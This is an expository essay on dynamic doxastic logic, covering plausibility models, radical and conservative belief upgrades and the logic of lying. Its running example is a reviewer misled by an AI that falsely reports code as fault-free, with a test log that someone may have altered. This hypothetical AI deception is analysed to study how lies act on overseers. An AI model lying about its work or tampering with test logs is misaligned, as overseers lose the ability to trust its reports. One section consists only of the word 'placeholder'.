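# Plausibility models and soft belief upgrades: how lies act on an overseer who revises beliefs

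## Belief as a ranking of possibilities

Dynamic doxastic logic studies how a believer's opinions change when information arrives. It represents her beliefs as a ranking, by plausibility, of the possibilities she has not ruled out, and new information changes that ranking. The approach was developed by philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists, and it suits the supervision of AI systems. An overseer, meaning whoever must judge an AI's work, rarely sees everything the AI did. She relies on reports and evidence, some of it wrong and some perhaps deliberately so. How much damage a lie does depends partly on what she believed before she heard it and partly on what she was prepared to believe next.

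### Worlds and their order

A possible world is one complete answer to every question that matters in the case at hand. Take a reviewer who has to decide whether a piece of code from an AI system has a fault. A log of test results came with the code, and someone may have tampered with it. Write *f* for "the code has a fault" and *l* for "someone altered the test log", with ¬ for "not". Two facts that can each go either way give four worlds. The actual one is (f, l): there is a fault, and someone did alter the log. The reviewer cannot see this from where she sits. Her own ranking runs

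(f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l)

where s ≺ t means that s is strictly more plausible than t. So she suspects a fault and trusts the log. Tampering strikes her as more far-fetched than a mistake of her own about the fault, which is why both worlds with an intact log come ahead of both worlds with an altered one. And if someone did alter the log, she would guess that there was a fault to hide, so (f, l) comes before (¬f, l).

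Baltag and Smets (2011), in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, give the general definition for the finite case. A plausibility model consists of a finite set S of worlds, a relation ≼ on S, a list of which basic facts hold in which worlds, and one world marked as actual. Read s ≼ t as "s is at least as plausible as t". The relation must be a total preorder: every world is at least as plausible as itself; if s ≼ t and t ≼ u then s ≼ u; and for any two worlds at least one of s ≼ t and t ≼ s holds. Ties are allowed, though the reviewer happens to have none. Strict preference s ≺ t is s ≼ t without t ≼ s. (Some authors draw the order the other way up, with the most plausible worlds as the largest elements. Nothing hangs on it, but it makes the papers annoying to compare.)

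In their chapter of *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, edited by Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), the same two logicians, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, give a test for whether she finds one world more plausible than another. We tell the believer that the truth is either s or t, and ask whether she believes it is s. If she says yes, she finds s more plausible, written s ≺ t; if she cannot choose, the two are tied. Four worlds make six such pairs, and the reviewer's ranking is the record of her six answers. Told that either the code is sound and the log intact, or the code is faulty and the log altered, she picks the former. The test doesn't measure how much more plausible (f, ¬l) is than (¬f, ¬l), and models that attach numbers to worlds matter only when a lie is told more than once.

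### Belief, conditional belief and their stronger relatives

Write ‖φ‖ for the set of worlds where a statement φ is true, and best(φ) for the most plausible worlds in that set:

best(φ) = {s ∈ ‖φ‖ : s ≼ t for every t ∈ ‖φ‖}

In a finite model, best(φ) has at least one member whenever φ is true in at least one world. For infinite models, we have to stipulate this. Let ⊤ be a statement that is true in every world. Then best(⊤) is the set of worlds at the top of the whole ranking. We can now give short definitions of five attitudes.

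| Attitude | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, Bψ | best(⊤) ⊆ ‖ψ‖ | ψ is true in all the most plausible worlds |
| Conditional belief, B^φ ψ | best(φ) ⊆ ‖ψ‖ | ψ is true in all the most plausible φ-worlds |
| Strong belief, Sb ψ | ‖ψ‖ ≠ ∅, and s ≺ t for every s in ‖ψ‖ and t outside it | every world where ψ is true ranks above every world where it is false |
| Safe belief at world w, □ψ | s ∈ ‖ψ‖ for every s ≼ w | ψ is true in every world at least as plausible as w |
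| Knowledge, Kψ | ‖ψ‖ = S | ψ is true in every world |

The reviewer ranks (f, ¬l) as the most plausible world, so she correctly believes that the code has a fault but wrongly believes that nobody altered the log.

Her belief in f given l depends only on the two worlds where l holds. Of these, (f, l) ranks higher, so B^l f holds, meaning that if she learned of the tampering, she would still believe in the fault. Given ¬f, the best remaining world is (¬f, ¬l), so she would still trust the log if she saw proof that the code is sound. Conditional beliefs are dispositions she already has before learning anything, and *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (van Benthem, 2007) treats them as a way to encode later revisions in the present model. In B^φ ψ, ψ describes how things stood before she learned φ. This timing makes no difference for plain facts such as f and l, since a report about the code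 does not change the code. It matters for statements about her own beliefs, because "there is a fault and you don't believe it" may be true when someone says it but becomes false as soon as she accepts it.

The reviewer strongly believes ψ when she ranks every ψ-world above every ¬ψ-world. She gives up such a belief only under direct contradiction, because any information compatible with ψ leaves at least one ψ-world, which outranks all the remaining ¬ψ-worlds. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 13*, distinguishes the attitudes using rows of four worlds much like the reviewer's. In her ranking, the belief that the log is intact is strong, because both ¬l-worlds sit above both l-worlds. Her belief in the fault is not strong, because (¬f, ¬l) sits above (f, l). Her false belief about the log is therefore harder to dislodge with indirect evidence than her true belief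 in the fault.

A belief is safe when no true information would make the overseer drop it. In symbols, □ψ holds at w if and only if B^φ ψ holds for every φ that is true at w. Equivalently, ψ is true in every world at least as plausible as w. At (f, l), the actual world, these are the first three worlds in the ranking, and f is false in the second, so her belief in the fault is true but not safe. The true statement "if the code has a fault, then someone altered the log" would make her drop it. This statement excludes only (f, ¬l), her favourite, and the best world left is (¬f, ¬l), so given the statement she would believe that the code is sound. Her only safe beliefs are that the code has a fault if someone altered the log, which is false only in the bottom world, and whatever is true by logic alone.

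Philosophers looking for what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief proposed that knowledge is belief that no further evidence would defeat. Keith Lehrer developed this view, and Robert Stalnaker formalised it with "evidence" restricted to truths. Safe belief is Stalnaker's notion under another name. If "evidence" also includes falsehoods, the result is K, where the believer knows ψ exactly when she would believe it given any information, true or false. This notion is very demanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) prefers to read Kψ as "she has the information that ψ". In van Benthem's example, a card player knows that there are 52 cards but only has beliefs about who holds which. The reviewer knows nothing about the fault or the log in this sense, since f and l are each true in some of her worlds and false in others.

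These attitudes differ in how many statements they cover. Four worlds allow sixteen different statements, one for each set of worlds. The reviewer believes eight of them, of which four are true and only two are safe, and she knows only the trivial one. She cannot tell which beliefs are safe by inspecting her own mind, because whether she believes, strongly believes or knows something depends only on the ranking, while whether a belief is safe also depends on which world is actual. The chapter in Bonanno and colleagues gives a corresponding law of the logic, that believing ψ is the same as believing that ψ is safe to believe. For example, her belief in the fault is safe in her top world, (f, ¬l), but not in the other three, which include the actual world.

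### Where the model came from

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory of rational belief change known by their initials, AGM. They represented a believer by a set T of sentences that contains everything it implies, and wrote T ∗ φ for the set she ends up with after she learns φ. If φ contradicts T, she has to give something up. The guiding idea is that she should accept φ and keep as much of the rest as consistency permits. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets 2015) lists the eight postulates that spell this out. The Success postulate requires that φ belong to T ∗ φ. Another postulate forbids an inconsistent result unless φ is itself a contradiction. Two more require that, when φ does not conflict with T, she add φ, draw the consequences, and give up nothing.

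All of these properties follow from a ranking if T ∗ φ contains exactly what is true in every world in best(φ). Success holds because the best φ-worlds are φ-worlds. Consistency holds because best(φ) is never empty if φ is true in some world. If φ does not conflict with her beliefs, it is true in at least one of her top worlds. In that case best(φ) contains exactly the top worlds where φ is true, so everything true in all her top worlds is also true throughout best(φ).

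The AGM postulates alone do not determine how the reviewer revises her beliefs. Let T be her beliefs, which are f and ¬l with all their consequences, and let the news be l. She must drop ¬l, but the postulates permit her to keep f, suspend judgement on it, or even believe ¬f. Her ranking determines that she keeps f, because (f, l) comes before (¬f, l). A colleague who ranked those two worlds the other way round would hold the same beliefs today, but would disagree with her about the code once both heard of the tampering. A list of an overseer's current beliefs is therefore not enough to predict how the next report will change them.

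The ordering goes back to Grove's *Two modellings for theory change* (1988), which drew on David Lewis's 1973 analysis of counterfactual conditionals. Grove arranges worlds in concentric spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds compatible with everything the reviewer believes, the next ring holds the worlds she would fall back on if those were ruled out, and so on outwards. To revise by φ, she takes the φ-worlds in the smallest sphere that contains any. She has four spheres, and each adds one world.

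AGM and Grove leave two problems, iteration and trust, for a believer who faces liars. AGM determines what she believes after one piece of news but not her new ranking, so it offers little guidance on how she should revise after a second. Success also requires her to accept whatever she heard last, and van Benthem and Smets remark that a single report can therefore override a long record of evidence to the contrary.

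Dynamic logics of belief revision address both by letting information transform the whole ranking, in more than one way. Hans van Ditmarsch's 2005 version used numerical degrees of belief. Van Benthem's 2007 version used no numbers and gave complete axioms for two rules of reordering. In 2008, Baltag and Smets extended the qualitative approach to many agents and to events that different agents perceive differently. They objected that, in the numerical versions, each author had a different formula for combining degrees, with no clear reason to prefer any of them. The objection is fair, but numbers can record that a belief has become slightly firmer while every world keeps its place in the ranking, which an order alone cannot do.

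### What the model takes for granted

The reviewer is logically omniscient, meaning that she believes every logical consequence of what she believes. This is because the model defines belief as truth throughout a set of worlds, and whatever follows from ψ is true wherever ψ is true. Real people are not logically omniscient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. The assumption causes a problem for code review because whether a program meets its specification is often a logical consequence of the program text and the specification. A logically omniscient reviewer who had read both would then have no use for a test log. The example makes sense only if f depends on something she has not read, such as the contents of a library that she cannot open.

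Her set of worlds is also fixed from the start and includes the actual world, so she never errs by failing to consider it. A real reviewer might not have thought of tampering. She would then have only the two ¬l-worlds, and reordering them could not add the missing actual world. The facts stay the same while she deliberates; for example, nobody repairs the code in the meantime. Finally, she must rank one of any two worlds above the other or consider them equally plausible. Many authors relax this requirement and allow pairs on which the believer has no view.

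These assumptions mostly favour the overseer. If she ends up with a false belief, the cause must be the ranking and how the reports changed it, since the assumptions rule out poor logic and neglected possibilities.

### Why deleting worlds leaves no way back

The simplest account of learning is deletion, in which a listener who hears φ removes every world where φ is false. This works well for true statements from a source that cannot err. If such a source tells the reviewer that someone altered the log, only (f, l) and (¬f, l) remain, in their old order, and she now believes the truth about both f and l.

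Deletion had a worse problem in older models, which had no ranking. In those models, a believer has only a single set of worlds that she takes seriously. Suppose she wrongly believes ¬p and then hears p from an infallible source. As van Benthem points out, deletion then empties the set, and since every statement is true throughout an empty set, she believes everything, including contradictions. A ranking solves this problem because she can fall back on the most plausible remaining p-world. But even with a ranking, once the ¬p-worlds are gone, nothing she hears later can make her believe ¬p again.

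This does no harm when sources are truthful. But suppose the AI falsely reports that the code has no fault, and the reviewer treats the report as infallible. She deletes (f, ¬l) and (f, l), which leaves (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l). The actual world is no longer among her possibilities, and by the definitions above she even "knows" that the code is sound. If she later finds out about the tampering, she moves to (¬f, l) and still believes there is no fault. If a trustworthy colleague then shows her the fault itself, she has no f-world left to move to, so she must either disregard the colleague or delete everything and end up believing every statement.

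Baltag and Smets prevent this by definition, because their system allows ¬φ-worlds to be deleted only when φ is true. That rule is reasonable for modelling an oracle, but it means that deletion can't be applied to a lie. An overseer whose sources may deceive her needs an operation that reorders the four worlds without removing any, so that (f, l) stays in the ranking however far down a false report pushes it.

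## Radical and conservative upgrades, step by step

The radical upgrade, written ⇑φ, and the conservative upgrade, written ↑φ, reorder the worlds without deleting any. Each takes a ranking and a report φ and returns a new ranking in which the overseer believes φ. The radical upgrade moves every φ-world up, while the conservative upgrade moves up only the most plausible ones. In much of the literature on belief revision, ⇑φ is called lexicographic revision and ↑φ is called natural or minimal revision.

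### Three ways to take a report

The table sets both beside update, the deletion of worlds, which logicians write !φ. The old order is ≼ and the new one ≼′.

| Operation | Procedure | s ≼′ t holds exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Update, !φ | Delete every world where φ is false and keep the order of the rest | s and t are both in ‖φ‖, and s ≼ t |
| Radical upgrade, ⇑φ | List the φ-worlds in their old order, then the ¬φ-worlds in theirs | s is in ‖φ‖ and t is not; or s and t agree about φ, and s ≼ t |
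| Conservative upgrade, ↑φ | Take out the worlds in best(φ), put them on top, and leave the rest as it was | s is in best(φ) and t is not; or both or neither are in best(φ), and s ≼ t |

The conservative clause matches the definition in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025). Baltag and Smets give a shorter clause: s ≼′ t holds if s is in best(φ), or if s is outside best(φ) and s ≼ t. Read literally, it leaves any world that used to outrank the best φ-worlds tied with them. The reviewer, told that the code has no fault, would then rank (f, ¬l) and (¬f, ¬l) equally at the top, so she would not believe the report. In words, though, Baltag and Smets describe the upgrade as putting the best φ-worlds strictly on top, so they mean the same operation and the difference is only in how they worded the clause.

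Van Benthem compares the radical upgrade to a social revolution in which a whole underclass becomes the upper class. The conservative upgrade is like a ruler co-opting the leaders of the underclass and leaving the rest of the social order unchanged.

As long as φ is true in at least one world, all three operations leave the overseer with exactly the worlds in best(φ) as her most plausible, as the AGM postulates require of a single revision. So you can't tell from her beliefs right after the report which operation she used. The operations differ further down the ranking, which affects what she would believe if she learned something else.

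The conservative upgrade is also a special case of the radical one. Van Benthem and Smets note that ↑φ is the same operation as ⇑(best φ), a radical upgrade with the statement that is true in exactly the best φ-worlds. Substituting best(φ) for ‖φ‖ in the radical clause gives the conservative clause. For the reviewer, best(¬f) contains only (¬f, ¬l), so conservatively accepting "there is no fault" changes her ranking exactly as radically accepting "there is no fault and nobody altered the log" would. The AI never asserted the second half of that statement, which comes from her own trust in the log.

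### A false report, then news of tampering

Suppose the AI reports ¬f. The actual world is still (f, l), so the report is false. The reviewer's ranking before she hears it is

(f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l)

An update would delete the actual world, with the results already described. For a radical upgrade she lists the two ¬f-worlds in their old order, (¬f, ¬l) before (¬f, l), and puts the two f-worlds underneath, (f, ¬l) before (f, l):

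(¬f, ¬l) ≺ (¬f, l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l)

For a conservative upgrade she moves a single world, (¬f, ¬l), from second place to first:

(¬f, ¬l) ≺ (f, ¬l) ≺ (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l)

Either way she now believes that the code is sound and the log intact, and she is wrong on both counts.

Then she learns l, that someone altered the log. All three operations give her the same beliefs at this step, because each puts the best l-world on top. If her earlier upgrade was radical, that world is (¬f, l), so she accepts that someone tampered with the log but still believes that the code has no fault. If it was conservative, the best l-world is (f, l), so she correctly believes that someone tampered with the log and correctly suspects a fault again.

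Her earlier belief in f given l depended on one comparison, (f, l) ≺ (¬f, l). The radical upgrade reversed that comparison, but the conservative upgrade left it unchanged and so preserved the belief.

The overseer's ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, four of them between a world with a fault and a world without one. She originally preferred the world with the fault in three of those four. The radical upgrade reverses all three, while the conservative upgrade reverses only the comparison between (f, ¬l) and (¬f, ¬l), which has to be reversed for her to believe the report.

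The radical upgrade also weakens her false belief that nobody altered the log. She still holds the belief, but it is no longer strong, because (¬f, l) now sits above (f, ¬l). Suppose she then learns the true information that the code has a fault or someone altered the log, or both. This rules out only her top world, so she moves to (¬f, l) and is right about the log but wrong about the code. After the conservative upgrade, the same information would take her to (f, ¬l), where she is right about the code but wrong about the log. Conservative listeners therefore don't always end up closer to the truth.

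Baltag and Smets have an example that comes out in favour of the radical upgrade, because there the first report is true. Charles, a pollster, thinks it most plausible that Mary will vote Democrat, next that she won't vote, and least plausible that she will vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do. He hears that she won't vote Democrat. Under both upgrades he comes to believe that she won't vote. Suppose he then learns that she will. After a radical upgrade he still rejects "Democrat" and correctly concludes "Republican". After a conservative upgrade "Democrat" is next in line, and he goes back to his original mistake. (The paper prints "Republican" for this last case too, but that is a slip, as its own diagram of the ranking and his older belief both require "Democrat".)

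So the radical upgrade preserves a report through later surprises, while the conservative upgrade drops it as soon as the situation turns out different from what the listener assumed. Which is better depends on whether the report was true. Whether the listener keeps the report should also depend on where it came from. If the AI based its verdict on the log, news of tampering removes the grounds for the verdict, and the reviewer ought to drop it. If the AI inspected the code line by line, the news has little bearing on the verdict. Neither upgrade can distinguish these cases, because the input in both is just the statement ¬f.

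### Computing the outcome from axioms

With four worlds it is easy to draw the ranking and look. For larger models, and for proofs about all models at once, logicians use axioms that turn a question about the ranking after a report into a question about the ranking before it. Write [⇑φ]χ for "χ holds after a radical upgrade with φ", and [↑φ]χ for the conservative version. Write K̃χ for "χ is true in at least one world", which is short for ¬K¬χ. For plain facts such as f and l, the axioms for belief in van Benthem and Smets come down to the following:

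[⇑φ]B^α ψ ↔ (K̃(φ ∧ α) ∧ B^(φ∧α) ψ) ∨ (¬K̃(φ ∧ α) ∧ B^α ψ)

[↑φ]B^α ψ ↔ (B^φ ¬α ∧ B^α ψ) ∨ (¬B^φ ¬α ∧ B^(φ∧α) ψ)

Under the radical axiom, she believes ψ given α after a radical upgrade with φ if and only if, before the upgrade, either φ and α were compatible and she believed ψ given both, or they were incompatible and she believed ψ given α. This holds because a radical upgrade puts all the φ-worlds on top without changing the order among them. If any φ-worlds satisfy α, the best of those become the best α-worlds overall. If none do, every α-world is a ¬φ-world, and the upgrade doesn't change the order among those either.

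The conservative axiom differs only in the test that separates the cases, which is whether she would have believed ¬α on accepting φ. If so, the worlds she promotes are all ¬α-worlds, and her beliefs conditional on α don't change.

We take φ to be ¬f and α to be l. "No fault" and "altered log" are compatible, since (¬f, l) is one of her worlds. By the radical axiom, she therefore believes, given l, everything she used to believe given both ¬f and l, which trivially includes ¬f. Under the conservative axiom, the result depends on whether she would have trusted the log on accepting that there is no fault. She would have, because (¬f, ¬l) is her best ¬f-world, so she keeps her old beliefs given l, including f. These results match the earlier ones, and we did not need to build either new ranking.

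(Anyone who goes back to the 2007 paper in which van Benthem first gave these axioms should know that they lack the negated condition in one of the two cases. A footnote explains that, for the radical axiom, propositional logic makes it superfluous. The reviewer is a counterexample: she believed f given l beforehand, so without the condition the radical axiom would have her believe it afterwards too, and she doesn't. The 2015 chapter includes the condition.)

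When a report is about the overseer's own beliefs, the upgrade may change whether the report is true, so the axioms need a correction. The corrected radical axiom has [⇑φ]α and [⇑φ]ψ in place of α and ψ on its right-hand side, and the conservative axiom changes in the same way.

The axioms buy a complete logic. Add them to any complete set of axioms for conditional belief, together with some easy ones (an upgrade changes no plain facts, and we may move it past "not" and "and"), and every formula that holds in all plausibility models has a proof. The method is to rewrite. Take a formula with upgrades in it, start from the innermost one, and push it inwards with the axioms until it disappears. Suppose we want to know whether the reviewer believes ¬f after two radical upgrades, first with ¬f and then with l:

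[⇑¬f][⇑l]B¬f

Since l is possible, [⇑l]B¬f reduces to B^l ¬f. That leaves [⇑¬f]B^l ¬f, which reduces to B^(¬f∧l) ¬f. This formula is true whatever her ranking. Such reductions always end in a static formula, which describes her present conditional beliefs and contains no upgrades. The static logic is decidable (a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid), so the dynamic logic is decidable too.

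This works only because the axioms cover conditional belief. The first rewriting step produces a conditional belief, so an axiom for plain belief alone could handle one report but not a second, a limitation AGM shares.

The rewriting also implies that the overseer's present ranking, together with how she will take each report, already fixes everything she will believe after any series of reports. Van Benthem and Smets find this consequence a little too strong. In principle, someone who knew the reviewer's ranking and how she takes reports could work out beforehand which false reports would mislead her about the fault and which later discoveries would correct her.

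### Postulates for repeated revision

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) extended the AGM account of single revisions to sequences of revisions by adding four postulates. They argued that the AGM postulates alone are too weak to protect a believer's conditional beliefs, and so permit improper responses to a series of observations.

In AGM, the new beliefs depend only on the old beliefs and the news. Two people who share their beliefs but not their rankings, like the reviewer and her colleague, would therefore always respond to the same news with the same new beliefs, which cannot be right. Darwiche and Pearl began by making revision act on an epistemic state, which includes both the beliefs and the ranking that supports them. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, give each postulate in two equivalent forms, one about beliefs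 and one about the order of worlds. Let φ be the first report and χ the second.

| Postulate | In terms of belief | In terms of the order after φ |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If χ implies φ, then φ followed by χ leads to the same beliefs as χ alone | The order among φ-worlds is as before |
| C2 | If χ implies ¬φ, then φ followed by χ leads to the same beliefs as χ alone | The order among ¬φ-worlds is as before |
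| C3 | If she would believe φ after χ alone, she believes it after φ followed by χ | A φ-world strictly above a ¬φ-world stays strictly above it |
| C4 | If she would not believe ¬φ after χ alone, she does not believe it after φ followed by χ | A φ-world at least as plausible as a ¬φ-world stays so |

The pairwise test for plausibility shows why the two forms match. For any two φ-worlds, let χ be the statement "the truth is one of these two worlds". C1 then requires her answer to be the same whether or not she heard φ first, which means that φ doesn't change the order of the two worlds.

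Taken together, the order versions allow φ-worlds to rise relative to ¬φ-worlds and forbid any other change to the order. Both upgrades satisfy them. Booth and Meyer point out that, of the revisions the postulates allow, natural revision makes the fewest changes and lexicographic revision the most. Deletion violates C2. If she deletes all the ¬φ-worlds and then hears ¬φ, she has no world left, but C2 requires her to believe what she would have believed on hearing ¬φ alone.

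C2 matters to anyone who has heard something false. If the reviewer applies either upgrade with ¬f and a colleague then shows her the fault itself, she moves to her most plausible f-world, which is (f, ¬l), and again believes what she believed at the start.

But if the second piece of news is l, none of the four postulates applies. "Someone altered the log" implies neither that there is a fault nor that there isn't, which rules out C1 and C2. C3 applies only if l alone would make her believe ¬f, and C4 only if l alone would not make her believe f. Since l alone would make her believe f, neither applies. A reviewer can therefore drop the AI's report or keep it without violating Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

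Chandler and Booth (2020) remark in *Revision by Conditionals* that most people in the field think the postulates need strengthening but can't agree how. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams call the framework itself the dominant approach despite well-documented shortcomings. They prove that the postulates conflict with Rohit Parikh's axiom that new information should change only the beliefs it is relevant to. Other critics object to the assumption, built into both upgrades, that a belief state is just an ordering of worlds. Booth and Chandler, in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, want principles that don't require this assumption.

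### The case for changing little

Craig Boutilier's argument for the conservative upgrade starts from the AGM ideal of keeping as many beliefs as possible. *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs* extends that ideal to conditional beliefs, so that a believer who accepts a report also makes as few changes as she can to her views about what would follow from what.

The reviewer's four worlds allow fifteen conditions that are true in at least one of them, and for each condition she has one most plausible world. The report ¬f must change that world for at least the four conditions that include both (f, ¬l) and (¬f, ¬l), because (¬f, ¬l) must become the most plausible world overall. The conservative upgrade changes only these four, while the radical upgrade changes seven. Chandler and Booth prove more generally that natural revision (the conservative upgrade) stays closer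 to the old ranking than any other revision method that satisfies AGM, if we measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairwise judgements on which they disagree.

*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) offers a second motivation for natural revision, tracing it to two principles, minimal change and naivety, where naivety means believing whatever nothing has contradicted. The listener takes a report to hold under current conditions, not under all conditions. Current conditions can't be just what she now believes, because the report may contradict that, so they extend to less and less likely possibilities until the report is possible. For the reviewer, they cover her top world and the next one down, which are the worlds where the log is intact. She therefore takes "there is no fault" to mean "there is no fault, assuming the log is what it seems",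 which is sensible if the log was the main evidence for the verdict.

The standard objection to the conservative upgrade is that it discards earlier information. It obeys a rule that Booth and Meyer label CB: if she disbelieves χ after accepting φ, and then χ arrives, she ends up with the beliefs she would have had if she had never heard φ. In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample, we see an animal that appears to be a bird, and as it comes closer we see clearly that it is red. A bird expert then examines it and tells us that it is not a bird. Surely we should still believe that it is red. But CB makes us give up that belief, because the expert's verdict contradicts what we believed after seeing the colour, and so we revise as if we had never seen it.

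Suppose we had no prior view about the animal's colour, whether or not it was a bird. A conservative upgrade with "red" moves the red-bird world to the top and leaves the red non-bird world tied with the non-bird world of another colour. If we then rule out birds, we again have no opinion about colour. Hans Rott, whom Booth and Meyer quote, complains that the operation accepts the latest report without reservation and treats the one before it "with utter disrespect".

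The reviewer is lucky to forget the AI's report when she learns of the tampering, because the report is false and without it she suspects a fault again. But CB works the same way whatever the surprise is about. If she wrongly believed that a colleague was on holiday, meeting him in the corridor would also make her forget the report, whether it was true or false. Over a long run of evidence, this forgetting limits what she can learn, and Baccini and colleagues note that conservative revisers cannot learn everything that revisers using other methods can.

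### The case for changing a lot

placeholder

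## What a lie does to a listener who revises

Both upgrades take only a statement as input. They don't represent who made the statement or whether the speaker believed it, so they cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. Van Ditmarsch (2011) adds the speaker in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. He treats lying as an action that changes a listener's beliefs, and works out the change for three kinds of listener.

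### Lying, bluffing and honest error

The speaker is a, and B_a φ means "a believes φ". A speaker with consistent beliefs believes φ, believes ¬φ or is undecided, and asserting φ is a different act in each case. In the running example, the speaker is the AI and φ is ¬f, its report that the code has no fault.

| Act | Precondition | The AI reports "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful announcement | B_a φ | after running tests that all passed |
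| Bluff | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) | without running any tests |
| Lie | B_a ¬φ | after a test that exposed the fault |

"Truthful" here means sincere. If a truthful announcement is false, it is an honest error, with the precondition ¬φ ∧ B_a φ. The AI makes such an error if its tests all passed but missed the fault. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, adopts Augustine's definition of lying. Augustine held that someone who says something true while believing it false is still lying.

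Van Ditmarsch considered adding conditions for what counts as a lie, for instance that the listener thinks φ possible, or that the speaker believes the listener does. He decided against it because a speaker may not know whether anyone will believe her, and we still call what she says a lie.

A speaker can tell her own lies from her own errors, because she believes what she says when she errs and believes it is false when she lies. A listener who has only beliefs to go on can't reliably tell the two apart, because the listener may be wrong about both φ and what the speaker thinks of φ.

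In a simpler version, the speaker stands outside the model and all her beliefs are correct. B_a φ then amounts to φ, so a lie is just a false announcement. She cannot bluff, because an all-knowing speaker is never undecided. (Van Ditmarsch illustrates this speaker with God and the devil.) This version helps the reviewer because nobody has to settle what an AI system believes.

### Three listeners hear the same lie

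The AI reports ¬f, and the reviewer believes f. The three kinds of listener respond differently when a lie contradicts something they already believe. If the reviewer had no view on the fault, it would hardly matter which kind she was, because all three accept a report that is compatible with their beliefs and end up with the same beliefs about the facts.

The credulous listener accepts every report, even if it contradicts what she believes. Her model uses arrows instead of a ranking. They run from each world to the worlds she takes seriously there, and the reviewer's arrows all lead to (f, ¬l). When she hears φ, she removes every arrow that leads to a world where φ is false, but she keeps the worlds themselves, because deleting them would delete the actual world whenever the report is false. The report ¬f removes all her arrows to (f, ¬l), and with none left she believes every statement.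 Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this listener to model public disinformation, and they quote Hannah Arendt's view that brainwashing ends in a refusal to believe anything at all. The credulous reviewer instead believes everything, which is no more use to her, since she believes both that the code is sound and that it is faulty.

The sceptical listener ignores any report that contradicts what she believes. One of van Ditmarsch's sources, a logician named Steiner, compares her to someone who hears unwelcome news on the telephone, shouts that the line is bad and hangs up. Here she benefits, because she keeps her true belief in the fault. But she would also ignore a true report that the log was altered, because she believes the log is intact.

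The revising listener accepts the report and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. She is the reviewer from the earlier sections, and she applies a radical upgrade. The table shows how all three listeners respond to the lie and then to two true reports, first that someone altered the log and then that the code has a fault.

| Listener | Believes after the lie ¬f | After the true report l | After the true report f |
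|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | everything | everything | everything |
| Sceptical | f and ¬l | f and ¬l | f and ¬l |
| Revising | ¬f and ¬l | ¬f and l | f and l |

Of the three listeners, only the revising one comes to believe ¬f while keeping consistent beliefs after the lie, and only that one ends up right about both the code and the log. Both results follow from the listener's readiness to revise. The credulous listener never recovers, because announcements only remove arrows.

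*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the contrast between the first and third listeners with a two-world example. Alice believes that she locked her office door. Bob, whom she trusts, tells her that it was open. In the standard model, which has no ranking, she comes to believe both that the door was open and that it was not. In the plausibility model, Bob's testimony reverses the ranking of her two worlds, and she believes only that the door was open.

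A listener might also record the contradiction and wait. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) uses a logic with a third truth value, for statements that are both true and false, so that a contradiction no longer implies everything else. It was inspired by Coup, a card game in which players lie about their cards and can challenge one another to show them. A player who hears two incompatible claims keeps both until a challenge settles the matter. The reviewer could likewise file f and ¬f as conflicting reports until she opens the library. Until then she would have no verdict on the code, whereas a listener with the reviewer's plausibility ranking always has one.

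### Ranking what the speaker might be doing

The revising listener can't see which of the three acts took place, since a lie, a bluff and a truthful announcement use the same words. A plausibility action model represents her uncertainty. It consists of a set of possible acts, each with a precondition, and a ranking of these acts for each person. In van Ditmarsch's model the speaker knows which act she is performing. The listener can't exclude any of them, and ranks them

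truthful ≺ bluff ≺ lie

He puts lying last because it seems worse than bluffing, and remarks that this is "about as charitable as we can be as an addressee". He bases this order on good manners, without considering how often the speaker has lied before.

We combine an action model with the listener's ranking of worlds in three steps:

1. Pair each world s with each act e whose precondition is true at s. These pairs are the new worlds.
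2. Let the plain facts in (s, e) be those of s.
3. Put (s, e) ≺ (t, e′) if e ≺ e′, or if e and e′ are tied and s ≺ t.

Baltag and Smets (2016), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, a reprint of their 2008 chapter, call this the Action-Priority Update. The listener ranks possibilities first by how plausible she finds the act, and uses her old beliefs about the world only to break ties. They present the rule as the natural way to extend AGM revision to events of many kinds because, like AGM, it gives new information priority over old beliefs. They also show that it can simulate many different revision policies with a suitable choice of acts.

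The rule does not handle hedged testimony well. Suppose Bob says only that the door *might* be open, and Alice suspends judgement. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility action model can produce this change. By the third step, two pairs tie only if their acts tie and their worlds were already tied, but Alice began with one world strictly above the other. The reviewer has no ties either, so no series of reports modelled this way will leave her undecided about the fault. Belardinelli and Zhang model the hedge by dropping the ranking and letting the announcement add worlds to those Alice takes seriously.

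### Why a believed lie is a radical upgrade

The outside speaker has only two possible acts. T is a true announcement of φ, with precondition φ, and L is a lying announcement of φ, with precondition ¬φ. The listener trusts the speaker and so considers T more plausible than L, written T ≺ L.

A φ-world meets only the precondition of T, and a ¬φ-world meets only that of L. Each old world therefore belongs to exactly one pair, so no world is lost or duplicated. We can now compare any two old worlds s and t.

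- If φ is true at s and false at t, their pairs are (s, T) and (t, L). Since T ≺ L, s now ranks above t, whatever their old order was.
- If φ is true at both, both pairs contain T. The acts tie and the old order decides.
- If φ is false at both, both pairs contain L, and again the old order decides.

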